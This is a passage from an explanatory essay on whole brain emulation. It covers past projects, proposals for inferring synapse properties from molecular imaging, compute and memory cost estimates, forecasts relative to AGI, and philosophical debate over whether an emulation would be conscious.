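Earlier projects tried to work without the wiring or the recordings. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build detailed models of rodent cortex. The team had no connectome, so they placed copies of reconstructed neurons in a virtual block of tissue and connected them where their branches came close. They then removed connections until the number of synapses matched measurements. Their most important recent model of rat cortex contains 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

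Some of the model's activity resembles that of living rats, and the team could reproduce several laboratory experiments with it. Critics such as the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that its wiring was only statistically realistic. It could have the right number of connections of each kind but lack every connection that a particular rat had acquired through learning. That may be acceptable for studying how cortex works in general, but it would be useless for copying a person.

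In 2009 Markram said that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The Human Brain Project, which he helped to launch in 2013 with European Union funding, ran for a decade and did not produce one. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management, and the project moved towards building databases and computing tools for other researchers. Its supporters can fairly say that these tools were useful, but the project's history is a reason to be cautious about any promised date for a human emulation, especially from someone raising money for one.

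Computers have since become large enough to run a model with as many neurons as a human brain, as researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai showed in 2024. They inferred the model's connections mainly from brain scans with voxels three millimetres wide, each of which would hold about two million neurons on average. Nobody knows how the neurons within a voxel are connected to one another, so the model does not reproduce any person's wiring.

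### Learning to read function from molecules

Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, propose to predict the missing parameters from detailed images of molecules. They compare their system to a compiler, which turns code written by people into instructions a machine can run. The system would take an image of preserved tissue that shows the wiring, the shapes of the neurons and the positions of important proteins. It would then give a range of likely values for the strength, speed, randomness and capacity to change of each synapse and each part of a neuron.

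To train the system, researchers would stimulate living neurons with light, electrodes or drugs and record the responses, then preserve the same tissue, label its proteins and image it. A machine-learning model would learn which molecular patterns go with which responses. It would need examples from hundreds of kinds of synapse and neuron under several conditions. Once trained, it could estimate the parameters of tissue that nobody had recorded, including a dead person's brain.

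This gets round the limits on recording, because researchers need to record only enough examples of each component, not every neuron in the brain. It also relies on imaging, where progress has been fastest. Kording and colleagues estimate very roughly that a dollar buys a billion voxels from a multi-beam electron microscope but 100 billion from the fastest light microscope for expanded tissue. A human brain at 10-nanometre resolution has about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels, so imaging it would cost about $1.2 trillion with the electron microscope and $12 billion with the light microscope. However, the fastest light microscopes do not yet resolve enough detail to trace every neuron.

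Some evidence suggests the idea could work. In some kinds of synapse, size and cell type predict a substantial part of the response, and software can identify which neurotransmitter a fly's synapse uses from an electron microscope image. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, is an encouraging precedent because it depended on a large standard collection of examples and agreed tests. No such collection exists for synapses, and one would be much harder to make, since a protein usually has a shape that researchers can look up, while a synapse's behaviour depends on its recent history.

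Kording and colleagues suggest testing the method first on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Experimenters can control exactly what light enters it, record the spikes that come out and identify most of its cell types. If the method fails even there, they write, "the program fails". They also propose testing whether molecular labels improve on predictions made from the known connectome alone in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Slices of cortex or organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells) would be simpler.

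They want the field to agree on the tests before anyone sees the results. The system would have to predict the size and timing of a synapse's responses under drugs that were not in its training data, how readily a neuron fires, and how a circuit's activity changes when experimenters switch some of its neurons on or off. Blue Brain had no shared set of measurements for checking such predictions.

The paper's appendix lists many ways the proposal could fail. Counting the receptors at a synapse may not show how many of them work. Some chemical states that matter may disappear after death, or current antibodies may not detect them. Small errors in each synapse might cancel out across a circuit or add up. Artificial neural networks usually tolerate small errors in their connections, but nobody knows whether brains do. If the finished model behaves wrongly, its builders may not be able to tell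 whether they missed a molecule or chose the wrong kind of model.

### Synapses that keep changing

Plasticity is probably the hardest part of the problem, because a scan shows a brain at a single moment. Synapses can change within minutes, and the branches of neurons remodel over days or weeks. Neuroscientists cannot yet track these changes reliably across a whole brain. Even the longest recordings of neural activity cover less than a hundredth of an animal's life.

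Suppose two synapses in a woman's brain look the same size. One grew during a conversation an hour before she died and would have shrunk back by the next day unless her brain consolidated the memory. The other has been that size for twenty years. An emulation that treated them alike would either lose an old memory or keep a trivial one. The difference may be visible in their proteins, but Kording and colleagues say nobody knows how much of a synapse's history its structure reflects.

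The model's rules for how synapses change must also be right. These changes depend on the order in which neurons fire, on neuromodulators, and on what the synapse has done in the preceding hours. If a slightly wrong rule strengthened a synapse by an extra 1% a day, the synapse would be 2.7 times too strong after 100 days. Real brains have mechanisms that pull such synapses back towards normal, so the model would need accurate versions of those too. Testers would have to run it for simulated months to be confident that it was stable. The Fudan model covered only about five minutes of brain time, according to Asimov Press.

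The molecular machinery of plasticity is probably much the same from one person to the next, so engineers may be able to study many other brains to learn the general rules by which synapses change, and use the scan only for the current state of each synapse. Researchers could test these rules on living human brain tissue that surgeons sometimes remove, which they can keep alive for a time and study with electrodes. But a slice in a dish does not sleep or live through weeks of experience, so for slower changes they would have to rely on animals and hope that the rules carry over to humans.

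*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, but respondents did not agree on which physical details matter most. They gave a median estimate of about 40% for the chance that someone could in theory extract any long-term memories from a static snapshot of a brain's structure, and also about 40% for the chance that someone could in theory make a successful emulation from a preserved brain.

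These answers are opinions about something nobody has tried, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Still, the answers suggest that neuroscientists consider the idea plausible but not probable. The gap between 70% and 40% makes sense if many of them think structure stores memories but doubt that a preserved brain would show all the relevant details.

### Objections in principle

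Some critics doubt that better microscopes would ever be enough. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that people are optimistic about emulation because computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, is popular and because connectomics is well funded. He thinks this optimism may be misplaced, and that emulation is at best no more compelling than other speculative routes to superintelligence.

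Computationalism gives emulation less support than it seems to, because it implies that some program could do what a mind does, but not that anyone could recover that program from a map of neurons. If part of a memory is stored in molecules inside the cell, for example, a perfect connectome would miss it. Defenders of emulation can reply, as Chalmers does, that a computer could simulate those molecules too. That answers the claim that emulation is impossible, but every extra level of detail makes the scan harder and increases the computing power the model needs.

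Zanichelli and colleagues would first use small animals to work out how much detail a brain model needs, but the answer may not hold for humans. If a fly model worked perfectly without gap junctions or neuropeptides (small proteins that neurons use as slow signals), that would be only weak evidence that a human model could leave them out. The mouse is a better guide, but even its brain is too large to record completely.

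Heylighen objects that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings, and this applies first to the body. The brain responds to hormones, blood sugar, heartbeat and signals from the gut, and a model without them might be ill or not function at all. Paralysed people show that a mind can survive without movement, but their bodies still supply the brain with everything else, so they answer the objection only in part.

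A virtual body might not need to be very accurate, however. Researchers built a simple model of the circuit that a zebrafish larva uses to hold its position in a current, gave it a virtual body and then put it in a swimming robot. The robot did the same in moving water by sight alone. So a circuit model can control a body only roughly like the original, at least for one reflex. For a person, engineers would also have to supply hormones and internal sensations at the right times, and they would not know how rough these could be until an emulation could tell them how it felt.

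## What a digitised mind would cost to run, and which route would arrive first

A virtual body and its surroundings would add little to the cost of running a digitised mind. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a virtual world convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations (single additions or multiplications) a second. About ten of today's AI chips could do that. Simulating the brain would take far more, and how much more depends on how detailed the model has to be.

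### Computing power and the level of detail

For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of parts by the operations each part needs per time step and by the number of steps per second. They extended past trends in computer prices to estimate when $1 million would buy enough processing power to run the model at human speed. In the table, the earlier date is based on how fast supercomputers had improved, and the later date on the slower improvement of ordinary computers.

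| What the model represents | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | When $1 million buys the processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008–2023 |
| Single neurons that spike | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| Proteins in each part of a neuron | 10²⁶ | 10 million | 2048–2093 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111–2201 |

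Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling the brain at the electrical level is detailed enough. Their optimistic date for spiking neurons has already proved wrong, because a million dollars still doesn't buy the 10¹⁸ operations a second they estimated this would need. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 67 trillion general-purpose operations a second, so for a million dollars to be enough, each chip would have to cost $67, which is about the price of renting one for a day and a half. Their cautious date of 2042 could still be right. The figure of 10¹⁸ looks like a slip, because the roadmap's own inputs multiply to 10¹⁹, but a factor of ten matters much less than the choice of how much detail to model.

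Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two scenarios in 2025. In the more realistic one, the model divides each neuron into five compartments and calculates how electrical currents flow through them. Its synapses become temporarily stronger or weaker when they are used in quick succession, but they have no long-term plasticity. The calculation is short:

- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 million operations a second = 3 × 10¹⁷
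- 170 trillion synapses × 80,000 operations a second = 1.4 × 10¹⁹

Synapses account for 98% of the computation. The total, 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, is about 700 times lower than the 2008 figure for electrical activity, mainly because the older estimate used a separate, detailed electrical model for the stretch of neuron at each synapse. One H100 performs 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second, so matching the total would take about 200,000 chips.

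AI companies usually quote much higher speeds for their chips, because they count special circuits that multiply large blocks of numbers. By that measure, xAI's Colossus computing cluster can do about 10²⁰ operations a second, which would be enough for seven emulations if they could use those circuits. But each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so a brain model has few such blocks to multiply and has to rely on the slower general-purpose circuits.

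### From 200,000 chips to 20,000

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* starts from the figure of 200,000 chips and reduces it to about 20,000. These are one author's rough estimates, and an AI model drafted most of the appendices containing the calculations, so the numbers need checking.

A simple program would need more than 200,000 chips. If it updated every synapse 10,000 times a second, it would have to read 27 billion billion bytes from memory each second. An H100 can read about three trillion bytes a second, so the program would need nine million chips, or perhaps 900,000 if it could reuse a lot of the data it had already read.

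Most of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so at nearly every step a given synapse's state only fades a little. A program can leave the synapse alone until the next spike arrives and then calculate all the fading at once, just as a bank can work out a year's compound interest without updating the account every second. This cuts the work on synapses by a factor of about 800. The neurons still need regular updates, so the total falls by a factor of only about 44, and the estimate uses 25 to allow for the overhead of sending spikes between chips. Storing numbers with fewer digits also doubles the speed. Even with long-term plasticity added, which the 2025 scenario left out, the estimate comes to about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which some 5,000 chips could handle.

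But 5,000 chips could not hold the model in memory. The memo puts the state of all the synapses, with plasticity, at 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model would need between 37,500 and 62,500 of them. The 20,000 chips in the memo's central estimate hold only 1.6 petabytes between them. The author gets there by storing numbers less precisely and by pruning, which means deleting the weakest synapses:

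| Case | Memory | H100 chips, as the memo rounds them | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synapses deleted | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Aggressive pruning | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The rounding is generous, since 2 petabytes would fill 25,000 chips. More importantly, nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing so many of its synapses. Pruning seems especially risky for a copy of a particular person, because a weak synapse might be part of a memory or one that later learning would have strengthened. Without pruning, the price doubles. If the variables that control plasticity also had to keep their full precision, the model would need about 4.5 petabytes and 56,000 chips.

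An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so even 20,000 of them could use about 14 megawatts, roughly 700,000 times as much power as a human brain.

### Speed and price

The model has to advance in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time. At human speed, the chips have 100 microseconds to compute each step, and at ten times human speed they have ten. If 20,000 chips share the brain, each holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them, plus time to exchange spikes with the other chips. The memo therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed. Adding chips would leave each with fewer neurons to update, but at a hundred times human speed a step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel between two chips and back.

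The limit on messages may be looser than this suggests, because spikes also take time to travel through a real brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain simulator that uses this delay. In the model, a spike sent from one processor to others is due after about 76 steps on average, so the program can send it while other calculations continue. But some spikes are due after a single step, and those would still hold up a very fast emulation.

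In the speed explosion scenario, the digitised engineers soon think hundreds of times faster than people. On 2026 hardware they would think at most five times faster, so the explosion could not get far without purpose-built computers.

They would also be very expensive. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. If the emulation ran at one to five times human speed, an hour of its thinking would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. The memo compares this with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's work. In early 2025, 40 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a similar figure of about $13,500 per subjective hour in response to *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*. They were very uncertain, and the middle half of the forecast ran from about $400 to $684,000.

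An AI built from scratch is much cheaper to run than an emulated mind. According to the memo's calculations, a leading language model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulated person would need several hours at $40,000 an hour. The two documents might differ in quality, but the emulation's would have to be vastly better to justify a price about a million times higher.

Few emulations could run at once. The memo uses a projection that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Together they could run about 2,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run 20. Hanson's economy, in which copied workers multiply until they outnumber everyone else, would need much cheaper hardware. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the price of memory had been falling by a factor of ten every 4.8 years. If that trend held, the price of an hour of emulation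 would fall from $40,000 to $200 in about 11 years, but by then AI built from scratch would be cheaper too.

Engineers might also cut the cost by training an ordinary neural network to imitate the emulation. Training it to imitate a few seconds of behaviour would probably be fairly cheap. But to learn how the emulation's beliefs and memories change over a year, they might have to run it for a simulated year, which would cost $350 million at $40,000 an hour.

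### Simulations on the scale of a human brain

Since 2024, at least two teams have run models with as many neurons as a human brain. Fudan University's 2024 model used 14,012 graphics processors, the same type of chip as the H100. It ran at about 1/120 of human speed, taking ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. According to Asimov Press, it had about 600 synapses per neuron, a tenth to a fifth as many as in a real brain.

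In September 2026, Feng and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in China described a larger model, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as Fudan's. It ran on 18,432 nodes (separate computers linked together) of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Feng and colleagues do not give its speed relative to a living brain. The model sustained about 24 million billion operations a second, only about 1% of the nodes' theoretical maximum. This supports the view of Zanichelli and colleagues that memory and the links between chips now limit large brain models more than processing power does.

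The new model is still far from a digitised mind. Its neurons follow the same simple firing rule as those in Eon's fly. It has no plasticity, because Feng and colleagues think there is too little evidence to set the rules for a whole brain. They estimated the number of neurons in each small region from one kind of brain scan and how strongly the regions connect from another. They drew the individual connections and their strengths at random.

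Random wiring also makes the simulation easier to run. The simulator can store a rule for generating a neuron's synapses instead of the synapses themselves, and regenerate them whenever the neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the brain, this technique and a more compact index together reduced the memory needed to 22% of the usual amount. Regenerating synapses cannot work for a copy of a particular person, whose synapses follow no such rule. Sandberg and Bostrom made the same objection to a 2005 simulation of 100 billion neurons, which generated its connections as it ran and took 50 days to simulate one second.

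The more detailed the simulated neurons are, the fewer a computer can handle. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of a mouse's whole cortex that used 145,728 nodes of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Its neurons were more detailed, but it had only nine million of them, nearly 10,000 times fewer than a human brain. The record for the number of neurons simulated is therefore a poor guide to how close anyone is to emulation.

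### Forecasts of the first human emulation

The date 2064, sometimes quoted for human emulation, comes from *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), which simulated 100,000 possible futures. Each simulation used random values for how much detail an emulation would need, how fast computers would improve, how much a project could spend on them, and how long scanning and neuroscience would take. Emulation arrived when computing, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

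An earlier version of the paper used different data on the history of computing. The results of the two versions were:

| | Earlier data | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance by | 2047 | 2053 |
| 50% chance by | 2059 | 2064 |
| 75% chance by | 2074 | 2080 |
| Chance before 2040 | 10% | 2.4% |
| Futures in which computers never become good enough | 51% | 20% |
| Last to be ready: computing | 32% | 56% |
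| Last to be ready: neuroscience | 51% | 35% |
| Last to be ready: scanning | 17% | 8% |

The dates changed by only about five years, but the most likely obstacle changed from neuroscience to computing. This matters because emulation would probably arrive more suddenly if neuroscience were the last obstacle.

The dates also apply only to futures in which emulation arrives. With the later data, including the 20% of futures without good enough computers lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%. The 40% figure still assumes that scientists can find a way to turn a scan into a working model, which many neuroscientists doubt.

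In *Computing cost floor soon*, a response to the earlier version, Hanson objected to a different assumption in the model, that the cost of computing will level off by about 2040 and never fall again. He found it very hard to believe that artificial computers would forever remain more expensive than brains, which nobody has optimised for cost. If he is right, the model underestimates the chance that emulation will arrive eventually. Sandberg warned that the model's inputs are mostly his own guesses.

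Later forecasts are vaguer. Max Schons, writing for Asimov Press, thinks a human brain will probably run on a computer within "the next few decades", and that emulations of simple animals such as fruit flies could arrive within years. The memo broadly agrees, but takes his forecast to mean a generic human brain with fixed synapses. A model that learned and had a particular person's memories would presumably take longer.

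Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise about "digital minds", meaning computer systems of any kind that have subjective experience. This category is broader than digitised human minds because it includes conscious AI built from scratch. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such a system would exist by 2050. Respondents judged brain simulations the most likely type to be capable of experience in principle, but expected machine-learning systems to have it first. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took the subject seriously.

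### Why AI built from scratch will probably come first

Forecasts for AGI vary widely, but most are earlier than 2064. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power have central estimates in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Surveyed AI researchers gave a later median of 2047, but that is 13 years earlier than the median in a survey held a year before. The wording of the question can also shift these dates by ten to fifteen years.

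The ranges overlap, so the dates alone do not prove that AGI will come first. If the most cautious AI researchers are right and neuroscience goes well, emulation could still arrive first. The better reason to expect AI first is that it has less far to go. In 2026, AI built from scratch already writes documents and software for paying customers, and its developers are extending systems that work. No one has yet successfully emulated a worm, and engineers would want to succeed with a mouse before they destroyed a human brain to scan it. The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and says that almost everyone who has considered the question expects AGI before emulation.

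*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that research on emulation might even speed up AI. The memo's estimate, based on how much past advances in AI owed to neuroscience, is that $100 million spent on emulation might bring AI forward by about a day. This average doesn't show how much a rare discovery that changed the whole field would speed up AI, but such a discovery would make AI more likely to come first.

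If AI built from scratch comes first and starts an intelligence explosion, digitised minds will not cause the Singularity, though they might result from it.

### What AI could and could not speed up

AI could shorten the wait for emulation considerably. Tracing neurons through images already depends on AI, and a sufficiently capable system could eliminate the billions of hours of human proofreading that a human brain would otherwise require. It could also design better experiments and find more efficient ways to run the model. But some of the work is physical, and better thinking would not make it much faster. The memo gives these examples:

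- Researchers who want to learn the rules of plasticity from neurons grown in a dish have to wait one to three months for the cells to mature.
- Preserved tissue needs time to absorb chemicals, set into a gel and swell. For one small block, this and the imaging take four or five days, and preparing a whole brain would take at least several weeks.
- Scanning a human brain in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that combines the best features of existing ones. Scanning it in a month would require twelve times as many.
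- Engineers would need to test the whole process on at least one mouse, which would add several months.

Most of these steps have to happen in order. Even with a superintelligence helping and about $10 billion of equipment, the author thinks the work would take six months if everything succeeded the first time, and probably more than a year. Testing would take up some of that time. An emulation running at five times human speed would need more than two months to live through a year, so engineers could not find out any sooner whether its personality was stable over that period.

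A year could easily be too optimistic, because nobody knows how many experiments it would take to learn the rules of plasticity. The author estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million measurements $5–10 billion.

A superintelligence might instead invent a different method, such as the microscopic robots that Kurzweil imagined in the brain's blood vessels. The author doubts this would happen, because any method would have to extract petabytes of data from a living brain without damaging it, but he admits he has not looked into this closely. This is probably the weakest part of the estimate, because people have a poor record of predicting what much more intelligent minds could invent.

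### What would reverse the order

Emulation could come first if progress in AI stopped well short of AGI. Existing methods might reach a limit, or governments might ban more powerful systems and enforce the ban for decades. Work on emulation could continue in either case, because the specialised AI that traces neurons would still exist and could keep improving.

A lucky discovery about the brain could have the same effect. If only the broad activity of groups of neurons mattered, the computing requirement would fall to the 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 2008 table, which about 15 H100 chips could supply. A much coarser scan might also be enough. Such a discovery is unlikely, because neuroscientists think the brain stores memories largely in individual synapses.

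Money would probably help only if it came soon and on the scale of current spending on AI. The memo estimates that an extra $100 million spent before AGI would shorten the wait after AGI by nine days at most, because AI could redo most of the research quickly.

Emulation could also arrive after AGI but before superintelligence. Governments might stop AI development once systems reached the human level, and use those systems to digitise people. The pause would have to last until emulation was ready. If that took twelve months and the pause had a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, it would have only about a 35% chance of lasting long enough.

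## Whether a digitised mind would be conscious

An emulation could be as competent as the person it copied and still experience nothing. A conscious being has experiences, such as seeing red or having a headache, and there is "something it is like" to be that being, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. No existing instrument detects consciousness. People assume that others are conscious because others behave as they do and have the same kind of brain, but an emulation would share only the behaviour. Whether it was conscious would depend on which features of a brain produce experience.

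### The functionalist answer

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on how a system is organised and works, whatever it is made of. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives an exact version of this view. ("Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience.) He defines a system's functional organisation by three things:

1. how many components it has
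2. which states each component can be in
3. how each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on those states.

Under Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, any system with the same organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. The principle applies only when the two systems are in corresponding states, since a sleeping twin does not share her waking sister's experiences. Their organisation must also match in enough detail to determine how each would behave in any situation. For a brain, Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

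This is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation, which requires the copy to follow the same rules as the original from one state to the next. The principle does not imply that everything that acts like a person is conscious. It would not apply to a machine that looked up all its responses in an enormous table, because the machine would have the wrong organisation.

Chalmers proposes the principle as a law of nature. He accepts that people can imagine an unconscious duplicate of a person without contradiction, but they can also imagine a world without relativity, so imagining such a duplicate doesn't show that the laws of nature allow one.

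Many people find the principle hard to believe. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could in theory reproduce the organisation of a brain, with people in place of neurons, and thought it bizarre that the result would have a mind. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre that a hundred billion neurons have one, yet they do. He concludes that intuitions about strange cases will not settle the question, so he offers an argument that starts from an ordinary person.

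### Replacing neurons one at a time

The argument assumes that functionalism is false and tries to derive something absurd:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a man's brain could have the same organisation as the original and yet experience nothing. Chalmers calls this copy Robot.
2. A surgeon replaces one of the man's neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did.
3. The surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron and lets the two chips exchange digital signals directly. This continues until no neurons are left and the man's brain is the same as Robot's.
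4. His organisation never changes, so at every stage he says and does what he would have done without the surgery.
5. He was conscious at the start and is not at the end, so his experience must either have vanished suddenly or have faded.
6. Both are implausible, so Robot is probably conscious after all.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing one particular neuron would switch it off. The surgeon could then turn the man's consciousness on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip. If the surgeon instead replaced the neuron a few molecules at a time, the replacement of just a few molecules would end his consciousness. Chalmers says that no known fundamental law of nature has a jump like this.

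Chalmers challenges the idea that experience would gradually fade by describing Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow and complains about the noise, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a distant rumble. He reasons as well as he ever did, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. His case differs from familiar ones because people's abilities fade along with their experience as they fall asleep, and the judgment of some blind patients who insist that they can see is impaired.

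John Searle imagined that a patient whose neurons were gradually being replaced might want to cry out that he was going blind, but hear his own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that a new thought like that would need a physical process to carry it. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the surgery, so none of them could be carrying the new thought.

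The fading qualia argument leaves open whether the copy might see blue where the original saw red. To rule that out, Chalmers imagines a silicon circuit installed beside the neurons it duplicates, with a switch between them. If the material affected colour experience, flipping the switch would change the patient's experience of an apple from red to blue and back without his noticing. *Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998) argues that this second argument has a gap that nobody can close. According to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025), Chalmers now thinks the fading argument is the stronger of the two.

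### The premise about Joe

The fading argument needs the premise that a conscious being whose mind is working normally cannot be badly mistaken about its own experience. Block rejects this premise. Mogensen reports that Block thinks Joe's mind is not working normally, because Joe's introspection has gone badly wrong. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because he has the same organisation as a healthy man, but this assumes the disputed point that only organisation matters. All the evidence for the premise also comes from people with ordinary brains, so it may not hold for someone who is half silicon.

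Mogensen denies that Joe has faded experiences. He compares consciousness to water: a clear, drinkable liquid isn't water unless it is H₂O. If the experience of watching the game is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and the pattern has to be in neural tissue, then replacing neurons with chips leaves the pattern the same but makes it less and less clear that Joe still has a brain. Halfway through, there is no definite answer to whether he has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. His experience therefore doesn't fade to pink or vanish at any particular neuron.

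A problem with this reply is that it implies there may be no fact about whether Joe is experiencing anything. It is harder to accept that there is no fact about whether a man has a headache than to accept that there is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap.

Chalmers does not claim to have proved his principle. He says the argument shows at best that silicon and neurons are on a par, and that people's reasons for thinking a silicon system conscious would be inconclusive in the same way as their reasons for thinking other people conscious. But he makes the alternatives look implausible. Anyone who thinks the material matters has to accept that consciousness could vanish suddenly, that a rational man could be wrong about his own pain, or that a man could be neither in pain nor free of it.

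### Searle and the simulated storm

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself in a room, following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside take his answers for those of a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of them. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics proposed a program that simulated every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is essentially an emulation. Searle's answer, quoted in the University of St Andrews' *Objections and Responses*, was that such a program would copy only the "formal structure" of the neurons' firing and leave out the brain's power to produce mental states. He thought a machine might also have this power, but not just because it ran the right program.

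His argument was about understanding, but many people make the same objection about consciousness. They say that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, so there is no reason a simulated brain should feel anything. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, replies that a simulation lacks properties that depend on what a thing is made of, such as wetness, but can have those that depend only on organisation, such as being a computer. If consciousness also depends only on organisation, a good enough simulation of a brain will be conscious.

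He also thinks Searle looked for understanding in the wrong place. The man in the room only keeps the process running, so we shouldn't expect him to have the experiences of the whole system. Chalmers extends the replacement argument to this case. In this version, tiny people replace the neurons one at a time, then take over each other's jobs, keeping records on paper, until one person does everything. If experience disappeared somewhere in this series, the result would again be someone like Joe.

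A running emulation also has causal powers, since real electrical events in the computer make one stored state lead to the next. Searle needs to say which further power a brain has and why experience depends on it. But functionalists cannot explain why organisation should produce experience either.

### Integrated information theory and the choice of hardware

According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a physical property that an emulation might lack. The theory measures consciousness by Φ (phi), which *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes as the extent to which the whole of a system influences its parts while the parts keep their distinct functions. A network in which signals travel only forwards, never in loops, has a Φ of zero because the whole adds nothing to its parts. Under the theory, it would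 be unconscious even if it behaved exactly like a conscious network with loops.

Theorists calculate Φ from the physical machine, not the program it runs. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer would probably not count as a single entity, but would break down into many small parts without meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. In an emulation on ordinary chips, the same circuits calculate one neuron after another, while the rest of the brain is stored as numbers in memory. A model neuron affects its neighbours only through these shared circuits. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch conclude that a digitally simulated brain would not be conscious.

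The same emulation could be conscious on one kind of hardware but not on another. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as a person if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Many chips described as "brain-like" save space by using one circuit to calculate hundreds of neurons in turn, so they would probably fail to meet this condition for the same reason as an ordinary computer. A suitable machine would need something like a separate physical circuit for each neuron and each of the brain's trillions of synapses.

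Suppose engineers built such a machine, ran a woman's emulation on it for a year, and then moved the emulation to ordinary chips to save money. It would carry on its conversations as before, but if the theory is right, it would no longer be conscious. Functionalists find this as hard to believe as the story of Joe. Supporters of the theory accept it because they hold that consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does.

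Critics of the theory have another objection, known since 2019 as the unfolding argument. For any network with loops, someone could in principle build a much larger network without loops that gives the same outputs. Researchers infer people's experiences from what those people say and do, so no experiment could show that one network was conscious and the other was not. The argument is also a problem for Chalmers. His principle covers only systems with the same internal organisation, so it does not guarantee that the network without loops would be conscious, and no experiment could settle that either.

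### Life, bodies and mistaken maps

The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He makes the case in the 2025 paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* and, more briefly, in the January 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. He says that he has no conclusive argument for his view and that it is a minority one.

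Seth thinks the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle" because no chip could do exactly what a neuron does. Some neurons apparently fire to clear harmful waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect replacement would need a metabolism too. Neurons also signal with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, and a chip would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

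Chalmers's answer to objections of this kind is that the principle covers only what would follow if somebody built a silicon system with the brain's organisation, so it would not be false if nobody could build one. But people could not be uploaded to silicon without such a system.

A more useful reply is that an emulation doesn't need a metabolism. The program could store the level of waste in each neuron as a number and make the neuron fire when the number got too high. It could also calculate how nitric oxide spreads. Seth's examples therefore show that an emulation might need more detail, and so more computing power, but not that it is impossible, unless the brain depends on something that no computer can approximate closely enough. Since the brain is noisy, the approximation would not have to be perfect.

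Seth also gives reasons to think that life matters for consciousness. He thinks the brain constantly predicts the signals that reach it, and that what people perceive is its best guess about what caused them. Some of those signals come from inside the body. The brain predicts them mainly to keep things like heart rate and blood oxygen within safe limits, and Seth thinks moods and emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well this is going. The work of staying alive continues down to single cells, which, unlike computers, constantly rebuild themselves.

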